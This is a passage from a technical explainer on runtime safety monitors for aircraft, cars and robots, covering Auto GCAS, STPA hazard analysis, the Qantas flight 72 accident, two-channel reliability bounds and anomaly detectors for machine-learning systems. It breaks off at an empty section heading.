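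Reported recoveries began at very different heights. Popular Science describes two pilots who passed out over a Nevada training range. Auto GCAS took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in its first save, the system pulled a jet out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact.

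Acting so late is the main protection against nuisance activations. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, lists the requirement that the system activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision. The designers let a recovery begin up to 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 60-degree dive above, the jet descends 260 metres in that time, which leaves plenty of room for errors in the map or the navigation. In the 10-degree dive it descends only about 50 metres. The buffer for all errors has to fit within that distance, so the system depends on accurate maps and navigation.

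False alarms have to be extremely rare because real emergencies are rare. Suppose 600 jets each fly 250 hours a year and the system saves one jet a year. If it also intervened needlessly once every 10,000 flight hours, it would intervene needlessly 15 times for each jet it saved.

Before Auto GCAS, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death among F-16 pilots. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, claims in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes.

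The same undated page gives the US government's count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives a slightly higher count from the manufacturer, quoting the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch as crediting the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) dates the company's announcement that Israeli F-16s would receive the system to 2 December 2026. The manufacturer's total may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on a page that still describes installations planned for 2019 and 2020 as future events. None of these counts includes needless activations, so they don't measure how often the system interrupts pilots for no reason.

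The US Navy also plans to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. The system succeeds in large part because mountains don't move, engineers know how an F-16 flies, and the recovery takes only a few seconds. A car in traffic has a similar amount of time, but the people and vehicles around it can change course.

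### A longer horizon means more false alarms

Even a good forecast gets worse with distance. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a simulated recovery may become more sensitive to noise as it gets longer, and the behaviour of other road users adds to the error. Suppose the example car's monitor forecasts the gap to a vehicle ahead. Its speed reading has a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 metres per second, and the other driver's unknown acceleration has one of 1 metre per second squared. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the gap after t seconds is

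√((0.5t)² + (0.5t²)²) metres.

The part due to the speed reading doubles when the horizon doubles, while the part due to the other driver quadruples.

If the errors are normally distributed, the monitor needs a margin of 2.33 times the typical error to catch 99% of the cases in which the gap will shrink exactly to the 2-metre limit. The last column of the table gives the chance of a false alarm when the gap will in fact be 7 metres, which is 5 metres above the limit.

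| Horizon | Typical error | Margin needed | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.3 m | 0.7 m | practically zero |
| 1 s | 0.7 m | 1.6 m | about 1 in a million |
| 1.5 s | 1.4 m | 3.1 m | 9% |
| 2 s | 2.2 m | 5.2 m | 54% |
| 3 s | 4.7 m | 11.0 m | 90% |

When the monitor predicts two seconds further ahead, it goes from almost never being wrong to being wrong most of the time. Even a sensor that measured speed perfectly would reduce the typical error at three seconds only from 4.7 metres to 4.5, because nearly all of the error comes from what the other driver does.

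A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting, because its forecast improves as the predicted violation approaches. Auto GCAS waits as long as it can. But the forecast horizon still has to cover the detection delay and the intervention time. The monitor in the table is excellent if these add up to one second, but if they add up to three, the designers have to choose between frequent false alarms and missed violations.

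Shortening the intervention therefore helps more than extending the forecast. Faster brakes, lower speeds and quicker fallback manoeuvres all allow a shorter forecast horizon. Hobbs and colleagues add that a larger backup set, calculated in advance, shortens the recovery that the monitor has to simulate.

### Dangers with no advance sign

Some dangers appear without any earlier sign that a monitor could use to predict them. If a child runs out from behind a parked van 15 metres ahead of the example car, the sensors have no earlier reading of the child. The car needs 31 metres to react and stop from 20 metres per second, so it can't stop in time. A tyre can also burst without losing pressure first.

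A monitor could still guarantee that the car stops in time by assuming that a child is about to run out of every hidden space. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, the car can stop within 15 metres only if it is travelling at about 13 metres per second (48 kilometres per hour) or less. It would therefore have to slow down for every parked van, although this would nearly always be unnecessary.

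## Failures missing from the hazard list

The example car's monitor has a rule about stopping distance, even though the car may not be able to stop for a child who runs out from behind a van. Other dangers have no rule at all. Engineers take most of their rules from a hazard analysis, a study of what could go wrong, so a failure missing from that analysis is usually missing from the monitor too. Goodloe argues in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that safety is a property of the whole system, so the rules have to come from requirements and safety analyses that experts in the field have validated.

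### From accidents to thresholds

Gautham and colleagues used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to get from possible accidents to rules for a simulated emergency braking system. STPA looks for dangerous commands and interactions as well as broken parts. It starts with the losses that must not happen and works down to conditions that a computer can test.

| Step | Example from the braking system |
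|---|---|
| Loss | A collision injures or kills someone |
| Hazard | The car is too close to the object ahead |
| Unsafe control action | The braking controller brakes but sends the speed controller the wrong braking status |
| Constraint | When the braking controller brakes, it must update the status |
| Measurable condition | If the commanded deceleration is above D, the status is not zero |
| Threshold | A number for D |

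To find unsafe control actions, analysts consider four ways each command can go wrong. The controller may fail to give the command, give it when it is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or apply it for too long or too short a time. The partial list that Gautham and colleagues published has 15 unsafe control actions for three commands.

The analysts then look for causes. For instance, the car might brake with the throttle still open because the speed controller has a faulty algorithm, because a message arrives late or because the braking status is wrong. Each cause gets its own rule. The throttle must be released whenever the status shows braking, the gap between messages must stay below a limit, and the status must match the commanded braking.

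A rule written for one cause of failure can miss another. The throttle rule applies only when the status shows braking, so it missed the unreported braking in the researchers' test.

The analysis doesn't supply the thresholds, and a poorly chosen one can make a correct rule useless. If the limit on the gap between messages is half a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres before the monitor reports a lost connection. If the limit is too close to the normal gap, ordinary variation sets off the alarm.

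### Where hazards drop out

Some hazards are left out of the analysis because nobody thinks of them. The designers of the corridor robot may plan for stairs, people and furniture but not for a lift whose doors open onto an empty shaft. STPA's standard questions help analysts think of more cases, but the analysts still have to come up with the answers.

Analysts also leave out hazards that they considered but judged practically impossible. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 30,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, so the analysts write no rule for that case. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables both sensors, such as a power surge, both fail together about once in 3 million hours.

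Other hazards are on the list, but the monitor can't observe them. Goodloe says this problem often delays projects and sometimes stops them. The hardware may be closed, or its maker may keep the data format secret. Engineers sometimes have to rewrite a rule to use only the data they can get. A rule about tyre grip might become a rule about wheel speed, which looks normal on an icy road until the car brakes. A monitor can also miss events that happen between samples. If it reads a valve's position once a second, it misses 70% of openings that last 0.3 seconds.

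Engineers can also write the rule down wrongly. In Goodloe's example, an engineer might turn the instruction "do not hit a pedestrian" into a rule that the car must stay five metres from any object in its path. He asks whether that is what the expert wanted. A car in a queue of traffic would constantly break this rule, and the rule would not cover a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, who is not yet in the car's path. The braking analysis has a similar gap. One of its unsafe control actions is a failure to brake when the system *detects* an imminent collision, which leaves out collisions the system fails to detect.

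Mathematical checks can catch some of these mistakes. Goodloe's group wrote a monitor that keeps aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart and proved that its formula gives the same result when the two aircraft swap places. A misplaced minus sign could break that symmetry, so the proof helps detect slips in the formula, but it can't show that the experts forgot a requirement.

The automotive standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which ISO 26262 leaves out. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers are supposed to make the known hazardous scenarios safe through better design and search for unknown ones through testing. Rules based on a hazard list address only the known ones. Finding a hazardous scenario during a test drive makes it known, but doesn't show how many remain unknown.

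### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect. The dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later, and the crew landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first dive.

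*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the dives to the way the flight computers checked their sensor data. Three sensor units supplied the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down.

The computers compared the three values 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. They had two defences against a faulty unit:

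- If a unit differed from the middle value by more than a set amount for over a second, the computers ignored its air data for the rest of the flight.
- If unit 1 or 2 differed from the middle value by more than a set amount, the computers held the last valid angle for 1.2 seconds.

After the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average of units 1 and 2 without comparing it with unit 3. Airbus later reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two short spikes from unit 1.

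| Time from the start of the first spike | Unit 1 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° (held) |
| Within 1 s | back to normal | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° again | 26° (average of units 1 and 2) |
| 1.6 s | back to normal | falls gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers did not reject the unit. They reacted to the 26-degree value as if the aircraft were about to stall.

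The middle of the three values would still have been about 2.3 degrees. The A330's computers used the middle value for most other measurements, but not for this one, because the sensors for units 2 and 3 were close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft slipped sideways, both could be wrong in the same way, which would make the middle value wrong even though the left sensor was correct.

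### What the safety assessment had listed

In its safety assessment, Airbus had foreseen the outcome, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous. It identified only one possible cause, two units sending wrong angles at the same time, and put its probability below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Airbus had also considered faults in a single unit and concluded that the computers could handle all of them.

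The list of possible faults supplied by the unit's manufacturer did not include repeated spikes. Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen only a few on any one flight.

Airbus introduced the flaw while trying to fix another problem. The original software, taken from the smaller A320, did not hold old values. During a test flight in December 1991, both sensors on the right temporarily gave wrong readings, and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. Airbus redesigned the software and added the 1.2-second hold. The company repeated its safety assessment, simulations and tests, but none of them included two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

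Other monitors on board did not prevent the dive either. According to the ATSB, the sensor unit had built-in tests for almost every potential problem, but none for this failure. Each flight computer had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams. Both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels accepted the false angle. The channels reported a disagreement about two seconds after the dive began, but only because they read the sensors at slightly different moments.

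The failure was also extremely rare. The ATSB knew of only three such failures in over 128 million hours of unit operation. The same unit had produced spikes for half an hour on a flight in 2006, with no reported effect on the aircraft's path. Only one of the three failures had made an aircraft dive, in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. That is a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, within the range of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ that the certification guidance allowed for a hazardous failure. But this estimate rests on a single event. If such events are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷, which includes rates above the permitted limit.

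Airbus sent airlines an emergency procedure within about a week. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the faulty unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the permanent repair. Airbus removed the 1.2-second hold, added further comparisons between the three angles and made the computers check each sensor for erratic readings. If a sensor fails this check, the computers ignore air data from that sensor's unit for the rest of the flight.

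The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw earlier by testing how the software handled every type of input in each mode, especially when it switched between modes. Such testing would be reasonable for one small function, but the ATSB acknowledged that it would be difficult for a whole flight control system.

### Why coverage is hard to measure

Coverage is the share of dangerous failures that a monitor would detect in time. If u is the share of dangerous failures missing from the hazard list, c the share of listed failures that the monitor detects and d the share of unlisted failures that it happens to detect anyway, then

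coverage = (1 − u)c + ud.

Engineers usually test a monitor by deliberately causing faults, which is called fault injection. If they inject 200 faults from the list and the monitor detects 196 in time, c is 98%, counting each fault equally. The coverage could still be much lower, as the next table shows for a monitor that detects one unlisted failure in ten.

| Share of dangerous failures missing from the list | Coverage |
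|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 54% |

The test result would be the same in all four cases. Gautham and colleagues, for example, injected faults to reproduce the scenarios from which they had derived their rules. This is a sensible way to check that the rules work, but it doesn't test scenarios missing from the analysis. They also argue that monitors at several levels improve coverage, because an error that one monitor misses often affects something another checks. That would raise d, but they didn't measure by how much.

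One way to estimate the number of missing hazards is to have two teams draw up separate lists. If one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30 and 24 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four are missing. This calculation, which biologists also use to estimate animal populations, assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams work independently. In practice, both teams are likely to miss the same obscure hazards, so more than four are probably missing.

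Accident and fault records help but are also incomplete. The ATSB found that airlines and manufacturers did not track faults in aircraft equipment well unless someone removed the unit for examination. If a pilot clears a fault by switching the unit off and on again, as happened with the spikes, the manufacturer may never hear about it.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Safety engineers often try to compensate for one imperfect system by adding another. They can multiply the two failure rates to find how often both systems fail together only if the failures are independent. For example, if a car's main software and a separate braking monitor each fail to respond correctly to one dangerous situation in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one situation in a million.

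Some situations are hard for both systems. Suppose 1% of dangerous situations occur in fog, each system fails in 10% of those, and neither fails in clear weather. Each then fails once in 1,000 situations overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the multiplication suggests. Rushby, in *architecture arguments and confidence*, gives the general formula for two channels A and B as

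P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ_A and θ_B measure how likely each channel is to fail in a given situation, and their covariance is positive when the same situations tend to be hard for both. Engineers can rarely estimate this covariance well, and Rushby notes that the same difficulty applies to a system and its monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way around the problem when channel B is simple enough that it might contain no faults at all. They look at the probability that B is imperfect, instead of how often it fails. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, put the result,

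P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

A perfect channel never fails, so both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the situation the car meets, so once we know the probability that A fails and the probability that B is imperfect, we can multiply them without knowing the covariance. If A fails once in 1,000 situations and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail in a given situation is at most 1 in 100,000.

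Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation, however long it runs. This is stricter than matching the specification, which Rushby notes may itself be flawed. A monitor whose specification omits a requirement is therefore imperfect, even if its code contains no errors.

Proving the monitor's code correct has limited benefit if its requirements may omit a hazard. Suppose the main software fails at most once in 1,000 situations, and the monitor has a 1% chance of a coding error and a separate 10% chance that its requirements omit a relevant hazard. The chance that the monitor is imperfect is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 11%, so the two systems fail together at most about once in 9,000 situations. If a better proof makes coding errors a hundred times less likely, this bound improves only to about once in 10,000.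 If a requirement is known to be missing, the monitor is certainly imperfect, and the bound is once in 1,000, the same as for the main software alone.

The result can be worse if the same hazard list was used to design both systems. Suppose the list has a 90% chance of being complete. If it is complete, the monitor is perfect and the main software fails once in 10,000 situations. If it is incomplete, the monitor is imperfect and the main software fails once in 100. On average, the main software fails about once in 900 situations, and the monitor has a 10% chance of being imperfect. Multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of about once in 9,000. But an incomplete list affects both systems, so the correct bound is 10% of one in 100, or one in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues identify this dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two probabilities as the remaining difficulty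 with the approach.

### Monitoring outcomes instead of causes

Designers can avoid listing every cause by monitoring the outcome they want to prevent. A rule that the car must keep its stopping distance covers a stuck throttle, a delayed message and a software error that nobody foresaw, because all three bring the car too close to the obstacle. One such rule in the braking study requires the car to be slowing down whenever the time to a collision is shorter than the time needed to stop. It also caught the simulated attack on the car's network, although the researchers had not written it for that.

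The list of outcomes is also much shorter than the list of causes. In their examples, Gautham and colleagues name three losses and two main hazards, but 15 unsafe control actions, each of which can have several causes. The Qantas case supports focusing on outcomes, because Airbus had listed the outcome and missed only one of its causes.

However, monitoring an outcome depends on measuring it correctly. The function that made the Qantas flight dive was an outcome monitor designed to prevent a stall whatever the cause, and it intervened because false data indicated one.

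A plausibility check might have prevented this. In steady, level flight, the angle of attack roughly equals the angle of the nose above the horizon. With the nose about 2 degrees up, a true angle of attack of 50.6 degrees would mean that the aircraft was descending at about 48 degrees. The ATSB lists comparing these two angles among several features that would have prevented the accident or reduced its effects. Such a check would not depend on why the reading was wrong. But the faulty unit's nose-angle data were also unreliable, so the computers would have had to take that angle from another unit. The ATSB adds that every extra check makes the software more complex and could introduce new errors, and that Airbus had not identified a reason to include this one.

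Outcome monitors on cars depend on their sensors in the same way. A distance rule cannot protect someone the sensors miss or the software loses track of, as happened in the Cruise crash.

The list of outcomes can also be incomplete. A monitor that checks only the distance ahead will accept an emergency stop on a motorway when the lane ahead is empty, even if a lorry is close behind. It would also miss a battery fire or a door that opens while the car is moving.

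### Turning written rules into monitors

Many things can go wrong in a chemistry laboratory, but safety manuals already describe many of them. *LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn written safety rules into monitors for laboratory robots. The researchers collected 203 rules from safety manuals, chemical hazard statements, reference works and experts, then reworded them to expand the set to 812 examples.

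The model translates each rule into a form with six fields. For a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the main ingredient of bleach, the fields are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions it applies to | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination container must not already hold an incompatible substance |
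| Severity | High |
| Response | Block the action |

Another program turns the completed form into a monitor. Before the robot pours acid into a container, the monitor checks the contents and blocks the action if they include bleach. All the tests were in simulation, where the software can look up the contents of every container. A real laboratory would need some other way to identify the contents, and a wrong label could make the monitor allow a dangerous mixture.

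The researchers tested the monitors on 70 unsafe scenarios. The best version caught 41 and missed 13 that the system could have caught with correctly completed forms. The remaining 16 needed types of check that the system did not have, such as tracking reactions that give off heat. Monitors built from forms that people had completed correctly missed those 16 too, so a better language model would not have helped catch them. These monitors also raised four false alarms in 30 safe scenarios.

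The model reproduced the condition exactly only 23% of the time on rules from sources it had not seen in training. It was much better at identifying which actions a rule applied to. Yang and colleagues suggest this is why the monitors were still useful, since the right check often ran even when the model did not write the condition exactly as expected.

In simulated laboratory tasks, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%. The higher figure comes from monitors built with an untrained version of the same model, not from a robot without monitors. The safety software itself counted the unsafe events, so neither figure includes hazards it had no check for.

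For one pouring task, the researchers used a separate program to judge the results. The full system reduced violations from 2.8 per run to 0.6. A filter that limited only the robot's position, joint angles and speed reduced them to 0.9 on its own, so most of the improvement did not require the written chemical rules.

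## Anomaly detectors for unforeseen failures

An anomaly detector might stop the corridor robot at the empty lift shaft even if nobody wrote a rule about lifts. The designers collect data from normal operation, and the detector flags anything that differs too much from that data, such as a dark shaft that looks unlike every corridor image they collected.

Such detectors are common in systems built on machine learning, partly because the correct answer is rarely available while the system runs. If a neural network estimates that the stairs are 3 metres away, the system may have nothing on board to check the estimate against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that engineers therefore use shifts in the input data as a stand-in for the model's accuracy. Researchers describe inputs that are unlike the training data as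 out-of-distribution. The term covers new kinds of object, corrupted images, gradual drift and deliberate attacks.

### Signals of unfamiliarity

One signal is distance from the training data. Before a neural network produces an output, it turns each image into a list of numbers, its internal features. Similar images tend to have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the familiar ones. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

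D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

where z is the new image's list of features, μ is the average over the training images, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. If there are two unrelated features and an image is 3 standard deviations from the average in one and 4 in the other, its distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5.

A detector that measures an image's distance from the average of the training images can miss anomalies. Suppose half the training images show the corridor by day and half by night. An image halfway between the two groups lies close to the average but resembles none of the training images. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag it because it measures the distance to the most similar training examples.

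Detectors can also look for disagreement between networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree where the training data determined the answer and to differ elsewhere. If a robot's program is partly random, a detector can instead compare several plans that the program produces for the same situation. But a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side will produce two very different groups of plans, both good. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures entropy instead of spread, because entropy stays low when the plans fall into a few tight groups, however far apart the groups are. Other detectors compare each plan with the one before it. *ActProbe* (2026) combines a measure of this consistency with the size of the planned movements.

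Reconstruction scores come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. If it was trained on normal images, it rebuilds them well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar image. Likelihood scores come from a model that estimates how probable an input is, given the training data. Römer and colleagues use a related method, random network distillation. They train one network on data from successful runs to copy the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, and it copies them poorly on unfamiliar inputs.

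The simplest check tests whether the system is operating in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain. A rule might require daylight, a speed below some limit or a position within a mapped area. People can read and verify such rules, but the rules can have the same gaps as a hazard list.

Designers also need a threshold for the score, and they usually set it using successful runs. Conformal prediction lets them limit false alarms to, say, 5% of successful runs, and Römer and colleagues provide this kind of guarantee. It does not limit missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures, so even a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

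### Unusual input, wrong output and danger

An unusual input, a wrong output and a danger to the system can each occur without the other two.

| Situation | Unusual input | Wrong output | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Christmas tree stands in the corridor, and the network still estimates the distance to the stairs correctly | yes | no | no |
| In the ordinary corridor, the network puts the stairs at 8 metres instead of 10 | no | yes | no |
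| The robot is moving at 2 metres per second, and the network correctly puts the stairs 0.6 metres ahead | no | no | yes |

A detector of unfamiliar images would raise an alarm only in the first case, where none is needed.

TaxiNet, an experimental neural network from Boeing, estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline of the runway. *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) explains that a small patch of skid marks may cause only brief errors, from which the aircraft recovers. A long patch could cause a series of errors that takes the aircraft off the runway. A monitor that flagged every wrong estimate would therefore often interrupt when the aircraft was in no danger.

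Torfah and colleagues instead train monitors to predict danger. They simulate taxiing in different weather, at different times of day and with different skid marks. They label each short stretch of a run according to whether the aircraft strayed too far soon afterwards, for example by more than 2.5 metres for over 10 time steps. The monitor predicts danger early enough to leave time for a contingency plan, such as handing control to a person. It also uses conditions such as the weather, which can be measured without the camera or the network. However, it can learn only from conditions that the designers put into the simulator, so they must still list some hazards in advance.

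### Monitors for vision-based landing

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They classify monitors by the problem each one targets:

- Operational design domain monitors reject inputs from conditions outside the design.
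- Out-of-distribution monitors reject inputs that meet the design conditions but differ from the training data.
- Out-of-model-scope monitors look for signs that the network itself is failing, which can happen even on familiar images.

By this definition, many methods called out-of-distribution detectors belong in the last group, because they examine the network's features or outputs. An abnormal feature could come from an unusual image or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly.

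The network was a small object detector, trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles fell within a standard landing approach. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edge content, and rejected images with extreme values. The third recorded the range of the network's internal features during correct detections in training, and rejected detections whose features fell outside that range. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, outlined it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there.

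The network made errors on 20.2% of the test images. The table below is calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of errors caught | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would have caught about a fifth of the errors, so the checks on operating conditions and image properties did hardly better than chance on this test. The monitor of internal features did about twice as well as chance. The check on operating conditions is still useful because it keeps the network within conditions that its designers have assessed.

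Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together, the three monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also wrongly rejected 31% of all images, or 39% of those the network had handled correctly. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, compared with 20.2% of images without any monitor.

In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images with brightness changes, noise, fog and two kinds of blur. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, and the image-property monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. It also rejected nearly every image under the lightest noise, although the network was right on 68% of them. Under a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only 16% of those errors. This blur probably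 changed the four measured properties too little to trigger the monitor.

The monitor of internal features caught just 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. This is likely because it examines the network's detections, and the network may produce none when it can't find the runway.

The study measured safety per image, not per flight. Landing software could make up for a single bad image using the ones before and after it, but errors and rejections probably come in long runs because consecutive images of the same runway look alike. The experiment also had no fallback controller, so it can't show whether rejecting an image would have made a landing safer. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors with such high rejection rates are not yet good enough for safety-critical systems.

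### Failure detectors for robot arms

The difference between unfamiliarity and failure is especially important for robots that learn many tasks. Their control programs, called policies, can take a camera image and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that such policies typically succeed in 30% to 60% of attempts at tasks they were not trained for. If a detector raised an alarm on every such attempt, about 30% to 60% of its alarms would be false.

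SAFE is a small network that reads a policy's internal features and estimates how likely the run is to fail. Gu and colleagues trained it on successful and failed runs of some tasks and tested it on other tasks. The table gives simulation results as the percentage chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one, so random guessing would give 50.

| Detector | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
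|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 80 | 67 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 81 | 74 |
| Likelihood score (LogpZO) | 80 | 71 |
| Disagreement between sampled actions | 71 | 71 |
| SAFE (simplest version) | 81 | 78 |

The detectors that compared features with stored or learned examples lost 7 to 13 points on new tasks. Disagreement lost almost nothing, probably because it doesn't depend on a record of past runs. SAFE did best on the new tasks, but many of the failures in those tasks were of familiar kinds, such as a missed grasp. Even the distance and likelihood detectors in this comparison used failed runs as well as successful ones. The test therefore measures how well a detector works on new tasks, which is easier than detecting new kinds of failure.

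Römer and colleagues built a detector, FIPER, that uses no failure data. It raises an alarm only when the observations have been unfamiliar for a while and the planned actions are also uncertain. Requiring both conditions reduces false alarms in new scenes that the policy can handle. They tested FIPER in five simulated and real environments and report that it was more accurate than earlier detectors and warned sooner.

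*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) later compared its own detector with FIPER and seven others. ReAP learns from successful and failed runs. It scores the current camera image, then predicts the image's features after the next planned movements and scores those too. When the researchers trained the detectors on seven simulated tasks and tested them on three others, ReAP had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.68. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raise no alarm, so guessing gives 0.5. The other five detectors in that test scored between 0.59 and 0.66. FIPER scored 0.60, down from 0.81 when all the tasks were familiar. For this test, the researchers set the alarm thresholds using runs of the new tasks, which a robot facing a task for the first time would not have.

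They also compared the alarm times with the start of each failure. The next table covers familiar tasks under a policy called π0. Its false-alarm rates are calculated from the published detection counts and accuracy.

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP | 78% | 5% | 4.5% of the run before the failure began |
| SAFE (simplest version) | 84% | 11% | 2% after |
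| FIPER | 85% | 12% | 18% after |
| Diff-DAgger | 99% | 93% | 12% before |

Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's uncertainty about its actions, gave the earliest warnings because it raised an alarm on nearly every run. ReAP also warned early on average, but missed more than a fifth of the failures. A failed run in this test lasted 535 frames, so ReAP's average warning came about 24 frames before the run ended, which would be 1.2 seconds at 20 frames a second.

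The warning times are approximate because a language model estimated when each failure began, and the averages leave out failures that a detector missed. In tests on real robots, Liu and colleagues recorded the alarms but did not act on them, so nobody knows how many failures intervening at each alarm would have prevented.

### What the learnability theorems rule out

Better training might improve these results, but mathematicians have shown that some detection problems have no general solution. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a condition that any learnable problem has to meet. In the simplest case, a detector must accept familiar inputs and reject unfamiliar ones. Let R_in be its error rate on familiar inputs, R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones and α the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. The condition is

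inf [(1 − α)R_in + αR_out] = (1 − α) inf R_in + α inf R_out,

where inf means the lowest value that any available rule can approach. On the left, a single rule has to handle both kinds of input. On the right, each kind can have its own rule. The right-hand side is zero if the available rules include "accept everything", which makes no errors on familiar inputs, and "reject everything", which makes none on unfamiliar ones.

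Suppose the corridor robot has seen only dry floors, and 20% of its images show a shine that looks exactly like water. Later, half its images show wet floors, and half of those have the same shine. Accepting shiny images gives an error rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, and rejecting them gives 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%. No rule based on these images can do better than 10%, so the condition fails. More training images would not help, though a moisture sensor might.

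*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection may be impossible to learn even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. The training data are only a sample, so if they include floors with a brightness of 0.4 and 0.6, they don't settle whether 0.5 is familiar. A detector has to rely on an assumption about how familiar inputs are distributed, and that assumption will be wrong for some kinds of novelty.

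The same work also gives algorithms for the cases in which learning is possible. Some of these cases are learnable only in a weaker, non-uniform sense, in which the amount of data needed can depend on the particular problem, and no fixed amount is guaranteed to be enough for every problem in the class. Designers who don't know what novelty to expect therefore can't know in advance whether they have collected enough data.

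The theorems therefore rule out a detector that is guaranteed, without assumptions, to recognise every kind of novelty. They still allow good detectors for limited kinds of novelty, such as heavy noise in a camera image. They also concern only whether an input is unfamiliar, and even a perfect novelty detector would miss a familiar input that leads to an accident.

### How far anomaly detectors close the coverage gap

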